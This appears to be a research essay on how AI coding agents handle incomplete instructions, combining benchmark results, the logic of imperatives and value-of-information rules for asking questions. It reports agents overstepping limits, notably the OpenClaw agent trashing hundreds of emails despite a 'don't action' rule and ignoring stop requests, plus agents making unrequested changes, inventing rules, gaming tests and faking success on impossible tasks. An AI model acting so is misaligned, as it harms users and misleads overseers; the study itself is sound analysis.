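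Each true requirement *r*ᵢ is a test that returns 1 if the finished project meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is the product *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ, which is 1 only if the project meets every requirement. An agent executes an instruction literally if the requirements it infers never go beyond the stated ones. It is "outcome aligned" if it delivers work with an outcome of 1 while the user's instruction is still incomplete.

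The retry case is closer to version 6 than to version 4. The owner who says "pay again" assumes that the first payment failed, just as the owner who said "duplicate" assumed that the paired records belonged to one customer. Both owners were wrong and could have found this out from their own records.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, though not necessarily at the start, because the annotators also counted evidence that turned up during the work, such as error messages.

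The 56% may be off for another reason. *RealSWE* (2026) examined first prompts from the same collection and found that agents or software tools, not users, had written more than half of them. Liu and colleagues don't mention removing such prompts from their sample.

### Sixty-four projects with something left out

Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark, TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Every task has five true requirements, and an agent can discover each of them by reading the project's code or records or by running an experiment. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

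A language model plays the project's owner, who has only some of the information. If the agent asks about anything else, the owner says "I do not know" and tells the agent to look in the project. The agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the owner complains in ordinary words about one bad consequence, such as an order charged twice, without stating the rule behind the complaint.

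In one task, an owner named Marek wants a nightly check that reports when a service's settings no longer match the approved ones. He complains that an earlier script raised false alarms whenever machines listed their settings in a different order, so the agent knows that order shouldn't matter. He doesn't say that a problem that clears up and later returns must get a new log entry. The agent can learn this only by studying recordings of earlier runs.

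Each model worked under three conditions. In the literal condition, its prompt said to treat the owner's messages as the complete specification and to leave other defects alone. In the partial condition, it got the same instruction, but the prompt described the owner's messages as evidence. In the full condition, it got the partial condition's prompt and an instruction that stated all five requirements. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026:

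| Condition | Requirements met, first submission | Tasks with all five met, first submission | Requirements met, fourth submission | Tasks with all five met, fourth submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 31.9% | 3.1% | 48.8% | 14.1% |
| Partial | 48.8% | 10.9% | 61.9% | 29.7% |
| Full | 88.8% | 64.1% | one submission only | one submission only |

GPT-5.6-Sol could do most of these tasks when it had the whole specification, but its completion rate on the first submission was 53 points lower when it didn't. The drop ranged from 53 to 67 points across the eight strongest models. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence helped all eight, but none matched its score with the full specification.

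Most of the later improvement depended on the owner's complaints. By the next submission, the eight models had fixed between 37.0% and 58.7% of the problems the owner reported, but at most 17.6% of those nobody had mentioned. Liu and colleagues also made three models investigate and write a plan before starting, and none completed more tasks.

Research tasks were harder. GPT-5.6-Sol completed none of them from the partial instruction, even after four submissions, compared with 33.3% from the full instruction. A missing software requirement often causes an error when the agent runs the program, but a missing research requirement, such as a control that an experiment needs, causes no crash. The agent therefore has to find it in the records.

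### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs from the partial condition, covering all twelve models they had tested, and gave each run one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent followed a rule of its own instead of the one the project documents | 25% |
| Agent ran a test that displayed the violation, but didn't fix it | 21% |
| Agent fixed the symptom the owner reported, but not the underlying fault | 11% |
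| Agent acted on the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10% |
| Agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| Agent broke a requirement it had already met | 4% |
| Agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down | 24% |

The first five causes, which account for 72% of the runs, all involve mishandled evidence. Few of these agents followed the owner's words too literally. In the largest group, the agent invented a rule that went beyond the owner's words, then defended it when the owner complained. Going beyond an instruction helps an agent meet the user's needs only if it reads the evidence correctly.

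The 10% that acted on the owner's mistaken belief are a harder case. One owner in TiGanEval proposes splitting some database text at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. An agent that does this follows the owner's plan but fails the task.

### Who set the requirements

A language model worked out these true requirements from existing tasks; they were not collected from real owners. Human experts then checked that an agent could infer each one from the project and that the evidence pointed to a single correct behaviour.

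Some requirements are open to argument. In Marek's project, deleting a set of approved settings must also delete the log of problems recorded against it. Marek asked for "a record we can audit", and another owner who asked for the same thing might have wanted the log kept.

The simulated owner is reliable, but it has limits too. When Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96.0% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the owner could have seen. However, the owner complains only when the work violates one of the five requirements, so the agent isn't penalized for unrequested work that violates none of them. TiGanEval is good evidence that current agents miss needs they could have found. It doesn't show whether users would want an agent to act on those needs without asking.

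The literal condition is also stricter than most people's idea of following instructions. Its prompt forbids the agent from using the project's documentation to infer anything the owner didn't request, whereas a careful human contractor would read the documentation even if they never went beyond the job.

### Asking a user who knows

In other benchmarks, the user has the facts missing from the request. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real reports of software problems. Agents worked from the short version alone, from the short version with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report, or from the full report itself. Being able to ask questions improved success by up to 74% over the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance this way, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

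However, the agents nearly always went ahead without asking unless they were told to ask. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, but later ones also rarely ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while its users interrupted it or pushed back in about half of their prompts.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, left the decision to ask to the agent. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five facts in each. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick one is. The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question is about one of the missing facts. The table shows how often each model solved a task within three attempts:

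| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Coding tasks, all facts given | Coding tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

Trinh and colleagues rejected any task that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking a question, so guessing rarely worked on the tasks they kept. In everyday work a guess is often right, and on an ordinary test a correct guess gets the same score as asking first.

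Asking about everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because many gaps appear only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of missing facts the agent asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant, so it stays low if either share is low. An agent that finds four of five missing facts by asking fifty questions has shares of 80% and 8%, and scores 14.5%.

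Users can't always give a useful answer, even when they have one. In October 2026, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested six models on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens, or roughly ten words, while the full specifications averaged 193 separate requirements. Simulated users answered the models' questions in one of three styles, which Chen and colleagues based on real developers:

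| User's style | Share of questions that clarified at least one requirement |
|---|---|
| Precise, with stable goals | 45% |
| Vague | 18% |
| Changes their mind | 21% |

Drawing out more information also didn't guarantee a better specification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions brought out the most information, but it then wrote the second-worst specification of the six. GPT-5.6-Sol's questions brought out the least, and it wrote the best specification. Presumably it filled many of the gaps with sensible assumptions about what such programs need. With 193 requirements and a ten-word request, any agent has to assume most of them.

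### When a question is worth its cost

An agent therefore needs a way to choose its questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory. Let *V*(now) be the expected value of the best action given what the agent believes, and *V*(after) the expected value of the best action once it has heard the answer. If *c* is what the question costs the user in time and effort, the agent should ask only if

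*V*(after) − *V*(now) > *c*

When the answer would settle the matter, the left side is the expected loss from guessing, which is the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess.

Suppose the shop's agent has to choose which record of each pair to delete, and a question takes the owner two minutes to answer. The other numbers are invented too:

| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss | Better choice |
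|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates on the records and no backup | 0.3 | 60 minutes | 18 minutes | ask |
| Delivery logs make the current address almost certain | 0.02 | 60 minutes | 1.2 minutes | act |
| The owner can undo the deletions in three minutes | 0.3 | 3 minutes | 0.9 minutes | act |
| The records have dates, and deleting the older copy suits every likely reading | 0 | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | act |

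In the last row, the agent may still not know whether the owner cares which copy goes, but it doesn't need to. Requiring the agent to ask until it was sure what the owner meant would waste the owner's time here.

The third row matches a result from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. When users could easily correct an answer, their assistant calculated that asking a question was often no better than acting at once. On household planning tasks where it couldn't rely on corrections, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many.

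A question is worth less if the user may not answer it usefully. If the owner is as vague as Chen and colleagues' vague users, who resolved something 18% of the time, asking in the first row saves about 3.2 minutes on average and takes two. The agent might then do better to look for the answer elsewhere. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), one person supervises agents on several tasks, and an agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help the others. The burden of a question also depends on who would have to answer it. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent got more out of each question when its prompt described the user's time as more valuable.

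Under this rule, if the records had no dates and the owner was available, the agent in version 4 should have asked the owner. But the rule only covers whether the agent decided well. An agent that guesses recklessly and happens to keep the right records has still done what the owner meant.

The rule also depends on the agent noticing that something could go wrong. An agent that doesn't realize a timed-out payment may have gone through will put the chance of a double charge at zero and see no reason to ask.

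### The case for keeping to the words

Even when an agent correctly spots a need, the user may want to decide what to do about it. Once the checkout owner knows about the lost confirmations, the module could check each payment's status before retrying, which slows down the checkout; leave uncertain payments for staff to review, which takes their time; or retry anyway and refund the extra charges. The owner has to live with the result and may know things that aren't in the logs. TiGanEval can't represent this choice because its owner answers unfamiliar questions by sending the agent back to the project.

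Predictability also matters. Fine's example of the robot and the vase relies on the idea that someone who names an action knows roughly what will happen. If an agent treats each instruction as a clue to some deeper goal, the same sentence can lead to different work depending on which files the agent happened to read, and the user has to check all of it. Users would also find it harder to ask for something modest when they want it, such as a crude split at every comma for a throwaway test. An agent that doubts the plan can say so before replacing it.

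Extra work can also damage the work the user wanted. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task in astropy, a software library for astronomers, where the request was to add one option to a function that writes tables. An agent working alone made a 24-line change that passed the tests. In another setup, other models reviewed the agent's plan, and one review raised the question of what would happen if a user called the matching function that reads tables. The agent added code for that case, which was not part of the request, and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line change failed the tests.

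Unrequested changes are common in some kinds of work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and left unrequested test or draft scripts behind in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Typical rates were lower.

### Whether users reject unrequested changes

The best evidence on users' reactions comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 real coding sessions and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request, often by changing code when the developer had only asked a question about it, or by adding new infrastructure when given a narrow task.

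Developers seem to have little patience with overreach. Among episodes with a visible ending, developers said they would undo or finish the work themselves in 13.3% of overreach cases, compared with 5.5% overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that undoing a change is easier than explaining what to remove.

Developers also objected when the agent filled gaps in a request badly. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that scrolls forever instead of numbered pages. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27.0% of the episodes, and in 44.1% of those the developer had left something important unsaid. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes, slightly more than the share for overreach. The categories overlap, because an agent that misunderstands a request may also do too much.

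None of this shows how often users welcome unrequested work, because a developer can keep or delete an extra feature without mentioning it in the conversation. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved versions. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest, but the figures don't show why. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined code changes that agents proposed to software projects. Most rejections were due to the size of the proposal or to circumstances in the project, such as someone else already making the same change. Flaws in the code were a less common reason.

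So users do reject some unrequested changes, and resent them when they happen. The evidence doesn't show that they reject most of them.

### Part of the instruction or part of good service

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges agents by the user's "effective mandate", meaning "the scope of action a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized". This is a sensible limit on what an agent may do, but it is less helpful for deciding what the agent has to do, because a reasonable user may have authorised many things without asking for them.

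A better test for unstated needs is whether the agent can carry out the request without addressing them. An agent can't delete one record from each duplicate pair without choosing which to delete, so the owner's preference is part of the instruction. A retry module has to do something when the first payment has already gone through, so whether it charges the customer again is also part of the instruction. Correcting misspelt postcodes is good service, but it isn't part of the instruction, because the agent can delete every duplicate without doing it.

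It is harder to decide what to do about a need that the agent had no way of discovering. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) grades assistants for a map service. In one example, a user searches for a hospital near a railway station and then asks, "How can I get there?" If the user has just arrived by train and has no car, driving directions would answer the question but would not help. The benchmark counts an unspoken need only if it affects whether the user would accept the answer and the assistant could have worked it out from information it had beforehand.

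Their second condition is fair to the assistant. Unlike the intent view, the delegation view includes it, so the two views differ on version 4 if the agent had no clue and no way to ask.

If a need is part of the instruction, the agent may act on it without further permission and hasn't finished until it does. If meeting the need is only good service, the agent can stop when the request is complete, and should mention the need rather than act on it. This distinction also affects how to read the drop of 53 to 67 points in TiGanEval, which combines two kinds of missed requirement. If a true requirement determines how to do what the owner asked, an agent that misses it has failed to carry out the instruction. If the requirement adds a further job, the agent has carried out the instruction and only lacked foresight.

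A fairer benchmark would let its simulated owner choose. TiGanEval would fail an agent that builds the retry module, leaves it switched off and reports that most timed-out payments have already gone through, even though many real owners would be happy with that work.

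## Whether an instruction can be neither carried out nor disobeyed

In version 6 of the shop owner's story, the agent finds that the paired records belong to different people, deletes nothing and tells the owner. Few people would say that this agent deleted the duplicate records or that it disobeyed. If it did neither, an instruction must have a third possible outcome.

### Instructions with a condition

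Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, identifies a prescription with a pair of propositions that can't both be true. One is true exactly when the prescription is satisfied, and the other exactly when it is violated. For "Close the window" the pair covers every case, since you either close it or you don't. "If it rains, take an umbrella" leaves a gap, and Vranas calls the prescription avoided when the facts fall into it:

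| | You take an umbrella | You don't |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | satisfied | violated |
| It stays dry | avoided | avoided |

An instruction to take an umbrella if it rains is neither carried out nor disobeyed on a dry day. Vranas compares such instructions to a conditional bet. If you bet that a woman will marry a man, on condition that he proposes, and he never does, you neither win nor lose. You would win if you had instead bet that the sentence "If he proposes, she will marry him" is true in the logicians' sense, because logicians usually treat an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false. Treating the instruction the same way would count every dry day as satisfying it.

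The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that people can comply with a conditional instruction by making its condition false. For example, someone told "If you go out, wear your coat" who can't find the coat can comply by staying in. Vranas replies that this person has only avoided violating the instruction. Dummett also thought the distinction pointless, because people who satisfy an instruction and people who only avoid violating it both have no punishment to fear and no reward to claim. Vranas replies by comparing "If it rains at noon, close the window at noon" with "If you don't close the window at noon, let it not rain at noon". Rain at noon with the window open violates both, and nothing else violates either. Without a third value for instructions that are neither satisfied nor violated, these two would be the same instruction, which they plainly aren't.

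If the shop owner meant "If there are duplicates, delete them", the agent in version 6 avoided the instruction, but so did any agent that ignored the message. This is awkward because only the agent in version 6 did any work for the owner.

Fine argues that a plan, rather than a single action, complies with a conditional instruction. A plan assigns an action to every situation. He rejects judging actions one situation at a time because that would fail to distinguish some instructions that differ. Suppose one instruction is to take either an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny, or a coat if it rains and a hat if it is sunny. Another is to take either an umbrella if it rains and a hat if it is sunny, or a coat if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny. Under both instructions, an umbrella or a coat complies in rain, and a parasol or a hat complies in sun. Yet someone packing for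 a trip would pack differently for each, so compliance has to be judged by the whole plan.

Fine adds that, seen this way, an instruction most immediately calls for a change in the hearer's readiness to act. The agent in version 6 was ready to delete any real duplicates, and the agent that ignored the message wasn't. A tester could tell which kind of agent they had by adding a real duplicate to the database and running the agent again.

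### Facts, information and strong winds

Fine asks whether the condition in a conditional instruction concerns the facts or what the agent knows. He notes that an instruction to thank the gods if the Continuum Hypothesis is true is little use to someone who can't find out whether this conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets is true.

Charlow's *Restricting and Embedding Imperatives* uses a harder example, borrowed from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are trapped by rising water, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves everyone, and blocking the wrong one kills everyone. Three instructions seem sensible together: "If they're in A, block A", "If they're in B, block B" and "Don't block either shaft". Suppose each conditional instruction requires only that the matching statement, such as "If they're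 in A, the rescuers block A", be true. Then the rescuers can satisfy all three instructions only if the miners are in neither shaft, which everyone knows is false. Charlow's solution is to tie the conditions to what the rescuers know, so that they should block A once they learn that the miners are in A, and leave both shafts open until they learn where the miners are.

Suppose the agent in version 6 had trusted the owner and deleted forty people's records without checking. If the condition concerns the facts, it never held, so the agent avoided the instruction. If it concerns the information the agent had, the agent carried the instruction out. On either reading, the agent didn't violate "If there are duplicates, delete them", but it did violate an instruction the owner never thought to give, which is to keep records that aren't duplicates.

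Fine also considers whether "If it rains, take an umbrella" still applies in a strong wind. On what he calls the defeasible reading, it means that you should take an umbrella if it rains and nothing counts against doing so. People need to speak this way because they can seldom list the exceptions in advance. A person who leaves the umbrella at home in a gale has avoided the instruction on this reading but violated it on the stricter one. The checkout owner's "Add a retry module to pay again" is similar, because the lost confirmations count against carrying it out, as the wind counts against taking an umbrella.

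The defeasible reading suits most ordinary requests, but an agent could use it to excuse itself by treating its own doubts as circumstances that cancel the instruction. The delegation view limits such excuses by making them depend on whether a reasonable person in the agent's position would have thought the user still wanted the thing done.

### Standing instructions

An agent never finishes carrying out the instruction "Always ask me before deleting". Vranas gives a similar example, "Be there at 3pm every Wednesday". Missing one Wednesday violates it, but being there on time every Wednesday so far doesn't satisfy it while others are still to come.

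If a user's instruction to ask before deleting anything is a single instruction, one lapse violates it permanently, and the agent seems to have little reason to ask next time. It is better to treat it as a series of conditional instructions, one for each occasion: if you are about to delete something, ask first. A violation on Monday then leaves Tuesday's instruction in force, and on a day when the agent has nothing to delete, it neither carries out nor disobeys the instruction.

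In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an instruction of this kind to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. It kept going while she told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

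Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", which lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an agent can hold only a limited amount of text, including the conversation and every email it reads. When the space fills up, the software compresses the older material and loses detail.

The agent's own account conflicts with the explanation that compaction removed the instruction to wait. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the rule, so an agent that had lost the original could have given the same answer. Even without the lost clause, Yue had asked only for suggestions, so compaction may not be the whole explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old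 mail from some of her other accounts, and it may have treated this inbox as part of the same job.

On any view the agent didn't do as Yue asked, but whether it disobeyed her depends on whether it still had her rule. If compaction had erased the rule, the agent acted against it without disobeying her, much as the agent in version 5 acted in line with a message it never processed. Even on the delegation view, the agent isn't excused just because it can't reasonably take account of a message it no longer has. A clerk who loses the manager's note doesn't gain permission to do what the note forbade. A user who gives a standing instruction can reasonably expect the agent to store it somewhere that lasts, as this agent did afterwards when it wrote the rule into a separate memory file, which compaction leaves alone.

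A prohibition can also go unbroken without the agent complying with it. Fine imagines someone who is told "Do not shut the door", races to shut it, and trips on the way. The door stays open, but Fine thinks it plausible that the runner hasn't complied, because complying means refraining. Similarly, suppose an agent is told not to delete emails without asking, tries to empty the inbox anyway, and fails because the mail server is down. It has deleted nothing, but it still hasn't complied.

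### Impossible instructions and honest reports

Vranas allows prescriptions that nobody could satisfy, such as "Let 2 + 2 be 5". Since this prescription has no condition, it can't be avoided, and whatever anyone does violates it. More often, an instruction becomes impossible with time. If a father says at one o'clock, "Be at the airport by three", and the mother says the same at two, they may have issued the same prescription, even though traffic has made it impossible by two.

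Suppose the shop owner writes "Restore yesterday's backup", but nobody made a backup yesterday. The agent searches, finds nothing and says so. The five views judge this report and the one in version 6 differently:

| View | The missing backup | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| State | not satisfied, since yesterday's data never comes back | satisfied, since there are no duplicates |
| Act | not satisfied, since no available action complies | avoided, if the owner meant "if there are any" |
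| Obedience | not satisfied, though the agent acted on the message | avoided on the same reading, and the agent acted on the message |
| Intent | not satisfied, since the owner still wants the data | satisfied if the owner's informed wish counts, disputable if only the owner's meaning does |
| Delegation | the restoration is undone, but the agent has met its duty to report | satisfied |

Only the delegation view accounts for the agent's report that it couldn't carry out the instruction. Users nearly always expect an agent to tell them when it can't do something, so it is reasonable to read most requests as including a second, unstated instruction: "and if you can't, tell me". An honest report satisfies that instruction but not "Restore yesterday's backup", because the backup still hasn't been restored.

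After hearing that the backup is missing, the owner still wants yesterday's data and may ask someone else to rebuild it from receipts. But after hearing that the paired customers are different people, the owner no longer wants the request carried out, because the false belief that they were the same was the only reason for it.

This is also why the owner's exact words matter less in version 6 than they seem to. If the owner had pointed to the pairs and written "Delete one of each of these", the agent could have done it. Leaving the records alone would then have violated the instruction as worded, though most owners would still have thanked the agent. Agents that fake success on impossible tasks, as many did on ImpossibleBench, hide from the user that the task can't be done.

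### Taking an item off the list

Instructions can also lapse because the user changes them. The linguist Paul Portner proposed that each hearer has a To-Do List to which an imperative adds its content, much as a statement adds to what everyone in a conversation takes for granted. According to *A preference semantics for imperatives*, each item on the list is the property of making something the case, and the list limits what the hearer may rationally do.

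Conditional imperatives are a problem for this account. Portner suggested in a footnote that "If the temperature drops, shut the window" adds an item to the hearer's list only once the temperature drops. Charlow objects that the speaker imposes a conditional obligation at once, whether or not the temperature drops. This matters for an agent because it would have no reason to watch the thermometer if its list were empty. Charlow turns the list into a set of contingency plans, one for each body of information the hearer might have.

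On Portner's account, withdrawing an instruction would mean removing its item from the addressee's to-do list. *Actually Scratch That* analyses retraction as an act that cancels whatever an earlier act set up, and holds that people can retract only their own acts. So a colleague who types "Never mind the duplicates" can't retract the owner's instruction, though a colleague with enough authority could override it with a new one.

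Withdrawing an instruction is also different from giving the opposite one. If a user asks an agent to delete duplicates and then says "Never mind", the agent may still delete them in a routine clean-up, but not if the user says "Don't delete them" instead.

A list handles withdrawn instructions better than the possible-worlds picture that Chellas used. That picture doesn't record which instruction ruled out which world, so it isn't clear which worlds a withdrawal should bring back. David Lewis first posed a similar problem about permissions. Yablo, in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, holds that a theory has to explain what making something permissible does and what else it thereby permits. For example, if the owner says "You may leave the Smiths' duplicates", that doesn't permit the agent to leave the Joneses' as well, although leaving both is one way of leaving the Smiths'.

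A To-Do List doesn't solve this, since the owner has made an exception to an item without removing it. It also doesn't record how items depend on each other. If the list holds "Back up the database" and "Delete the old copy", and the user withdraws only the backup, an agent that carries out the remaining item may delete the only copy.

Suppose the agent has deleted 25 of the 40 duplicates when the owner writes "Leave the rest". Vranas describes cancellation as making a prescription no longer binding. This leaves the prescription itself unchanged, so strictly the agent has violated "Delete the duplicates" without doing anything wrong. It seems more natural to read the original instruction as containing the condition "unless I change my mind", so that the agent has avoided it. The condition can't excuse an earlier failure, so if the deadline was four o'clock and the owner cancelled at five,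 the agent had already violated the instruction.

### Following a user's aims through a session

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tracks these changes by replaying a recorded session between a developer and a coding agent, using a different agent and a simulated user. Resending the developer's old messages wouldn't work, because a complaint that the first agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

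A language model therefore reads the recording and lists the developer's aims, the criteria for meeting each one, and the conditions under which the developer raised or dropped it. During the replay, each aim is in one of five states:

- **Blocked:** its conditions haven't yet come about. For example, the user won't ask for a test of a feature that doesn't exist.
- **Open:** the simulated user can now ask for it.
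- **Raised:** the user has asked for it.
- **Dropped:** it no longer applies, perhaps because a new fact led the user to prefer another approach.
- **Abandoned:** the agent has stopped making progress, so the user gives up.

The system records separately whether the agent has met each criterion, so an aim can be fully, partly or not yet satisfied. The most important distinction here is between dropped and abandoned aims. The user stops asking in both cases, but only an abandoned aim counts as the agent's failure. A log that recorded only the user's silence would not distinguish the two.

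To test the simulated user, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. The version told to avoid them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. But the simulated user made at least one request too early in 33.1% of replays, and in 52.2% it asked for work the developer had never requested.

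### Three parts out of four

The owner writes, "Back up the database, delete the duplicates, correct the postcodes and email me the count." The agent does everything except correct the postcodes. It has violated the instruction by Vranas's rule for "and", under which violating one part violates the whole. Fine's rule gives the same result. Liu and colleagues score each requirement one or zero and multiply the scores, so they would give this work a zero.

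Suppose a user gives an agent four jobs, one of which is to correct any wrong postcodes, and every postcode is already correct. The postcode part is then avoided, meaning it is neither carried out nor disobeyed. Vranas observes that "If you love me, kiss me" and "If you don't love me, kiss me" have opposite conditions, so one of the two is always avoided. Together they amount to "Kiss me", which a kiss satisfies. An avoided part therefore shouldn't count against the whole, and an agent that did the other three jobs has carried out the instruction.

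Kim and colleagues give partial credit. A language model lists goals from the recorded session, and the agent's success is the percentage it meets by the end, here 75%. They then adjust this figure for the trouble the user went to:

success × (messages the real user sent + 1) ÷ (messages the simulated user sent + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. If the real user sent five messages and the simulated one sends eight, the score falls to 75% × 6/9 = 50%. If the simulated user sends only two, it rises to 75% × 6/3 = 150%, while an agent that meets every goal with five messages from the simulated user scores 100%. The score therefore can't measure how much of an instruction an agent has carried out, though it may be a fair way to rank assistants.

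Even a simple completion percentage depends on how someone counts the parts. Suppose the owner asks only for the deletions and the email, and the agent deletes 39 of the 40 duplicates and sends the count. The work is 50% complete if all the deletions count as one job and the email as another, but 97.6% complete if each deletion counts separately.

A percentage also makes sense only if each part is worth something without the others. A backup is useful even if the agent never deals with the duplicates, but lighting the stunt double on fire without the protective suit is worse than doing nothing, even though the agent has done half of what the director asked.

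Vranas notes that his account leaves out instructions such as "Don't smoke; but if you do, at least smoke in moderation". Both the moderate and the heavy smoker violate this instruction, but the moderate one does better by its own standard. Partial fulfilment is easiest to understand the same way. An agent that does three of four jobs has not satisfied the instruction, but some ways of falling short are better than others, and which are better depends on what the user can do with the finished parts.

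## Who can tell whether the instruction was carried out

Suppose the shop owner's agent deletes 39 of the 40 duplicates and reports, "All duplicates removed." The owner replies "Perfect, thanks" and never opens the database. If an instruction is satisfied whenever the user accepts the result, the agent has carried this one out, but if acceptance is only evidence that it was carried out, the owner is mistaken, because one duplicate remains.

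### The apple and the punch

Bertrand Russell's theory of desire comes close to implying that an instruction has been carried out when the user accepts the result. *Ludwig's Punch And Bertie's Comeback* (Baumann, 2020) sets the theory against Wittgenstein's criticism. For Russell, discomfort sets off behaviour, and what someone desires is whatever brings that behaviour to rest. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, so food is what it wanted. By the same reasoning, what a user asked for is whatever would make them stop asking.

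Wittgenstein replied with the case of someone who wants an apple and gets a punch in the stomach that takes away their appetite. Russell's theory implies that they wanted the punch. In Baumann's milder example, a woman enjoys a cheese sandwich more than she would have enjoyed the ham sandwich she wanted. An agent that asks so many questions that the owner gives up has, like the punch, ended the request without carrying it out.

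Baumann still finds something right in Russell's view, because people learn what they want partly from what leaves them content. Someone who keeps getting what they asked for and keeps being disappointed has reason to wonder whether they wanted it. A user's reaction is therefore good evidence, but it can mislead. If the owner finds the fortieth duplicate on Tuesday and withdraws Monday's thanks, the database hasn't changed overnight. It is more natural to say the owner was wrong on Monday than that the instruction was satisfied for a day.

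What users look at affects their verdicts. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to rank coding agents, then showed them replays of their own past sessions with three different agents. Fourteen changed their rankings, and ten changed their first choice. If acceptance counts only when the user has seen everything relevant, then the facts about the work determine whether the instruction was carried out, and the user merely recognises them.

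### Matters of taste

The case for treating the owner's acceptance as the test is much stronger when the owner asks the agent to make the newsletter look friendlier. Contract law has long dealt with work promised "to the satisfaction" of a client. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, courts take this promise literally in matters of taste, but otherwise strongly prefer to ask whether the work would satisfy a reasonable person. Page's section *Sufficiency Of Genuine Dissatisfaction* describes an artist who promised a client a "satisfactory" portrait of the client and his wife. If the client dislikes the portrait, the artist can't claim the fee, however good the picture is. Courts reached the same result over a portrait of a dead child, although the father couldn't say what was wrong with the likeness.

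The California Supreme Court applied this rule to whether a set of leases was satisfactory, which is a question of judgement. It found that the rents, the length of the leases, the tenants' finances and other factors were too varied for a reasonable-person test, so it considered whether the dissatisfaction was in good faith. A client who likes a portrait therefore can't use the rule to avoid paying for it by claiming to be dissatisfied.

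When a user says "Design a logo I like," there may be no fact about whether the logo meets that requirement beyond the user's honest verdict, because the user's liking it is part of what they asked for. "Delete the duplicates" doesn't mention the user's feelings, so their acceptance is only evidence that the duplicates were deleted. Even with the logo, the verdict settles only the question of taste. If the user also asked for the shop's name on the logo and loves a version without it, the agent still hasn't fully carried out the instruction.

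### Four judges

For everything that isn't taste, someone or something has to judge the work. The usual candidates go by different information:

| Judge | What it goes by | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker | the final state, or fixed rules about the run | rejects good work its author didn't foresee, and misses faults its author didn't list |
| User | what the agent shows them and what they wanted | accepts faults they haven't looked for, and rejects work that fits their words but not their wishes |
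| AI model applying written criteria | a record of the run, or just the final answer | trusts a confident ending, or fails good work when it has strict rules |
| The agent's own report | the agent's record of what it did | claims more than the agent did, or passes on a false message from a tool |

A checker's mistakes come from its author, except when agents game the tests. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a checker whose eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of two others. A rule added later caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed.

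### When the agent says it has finished

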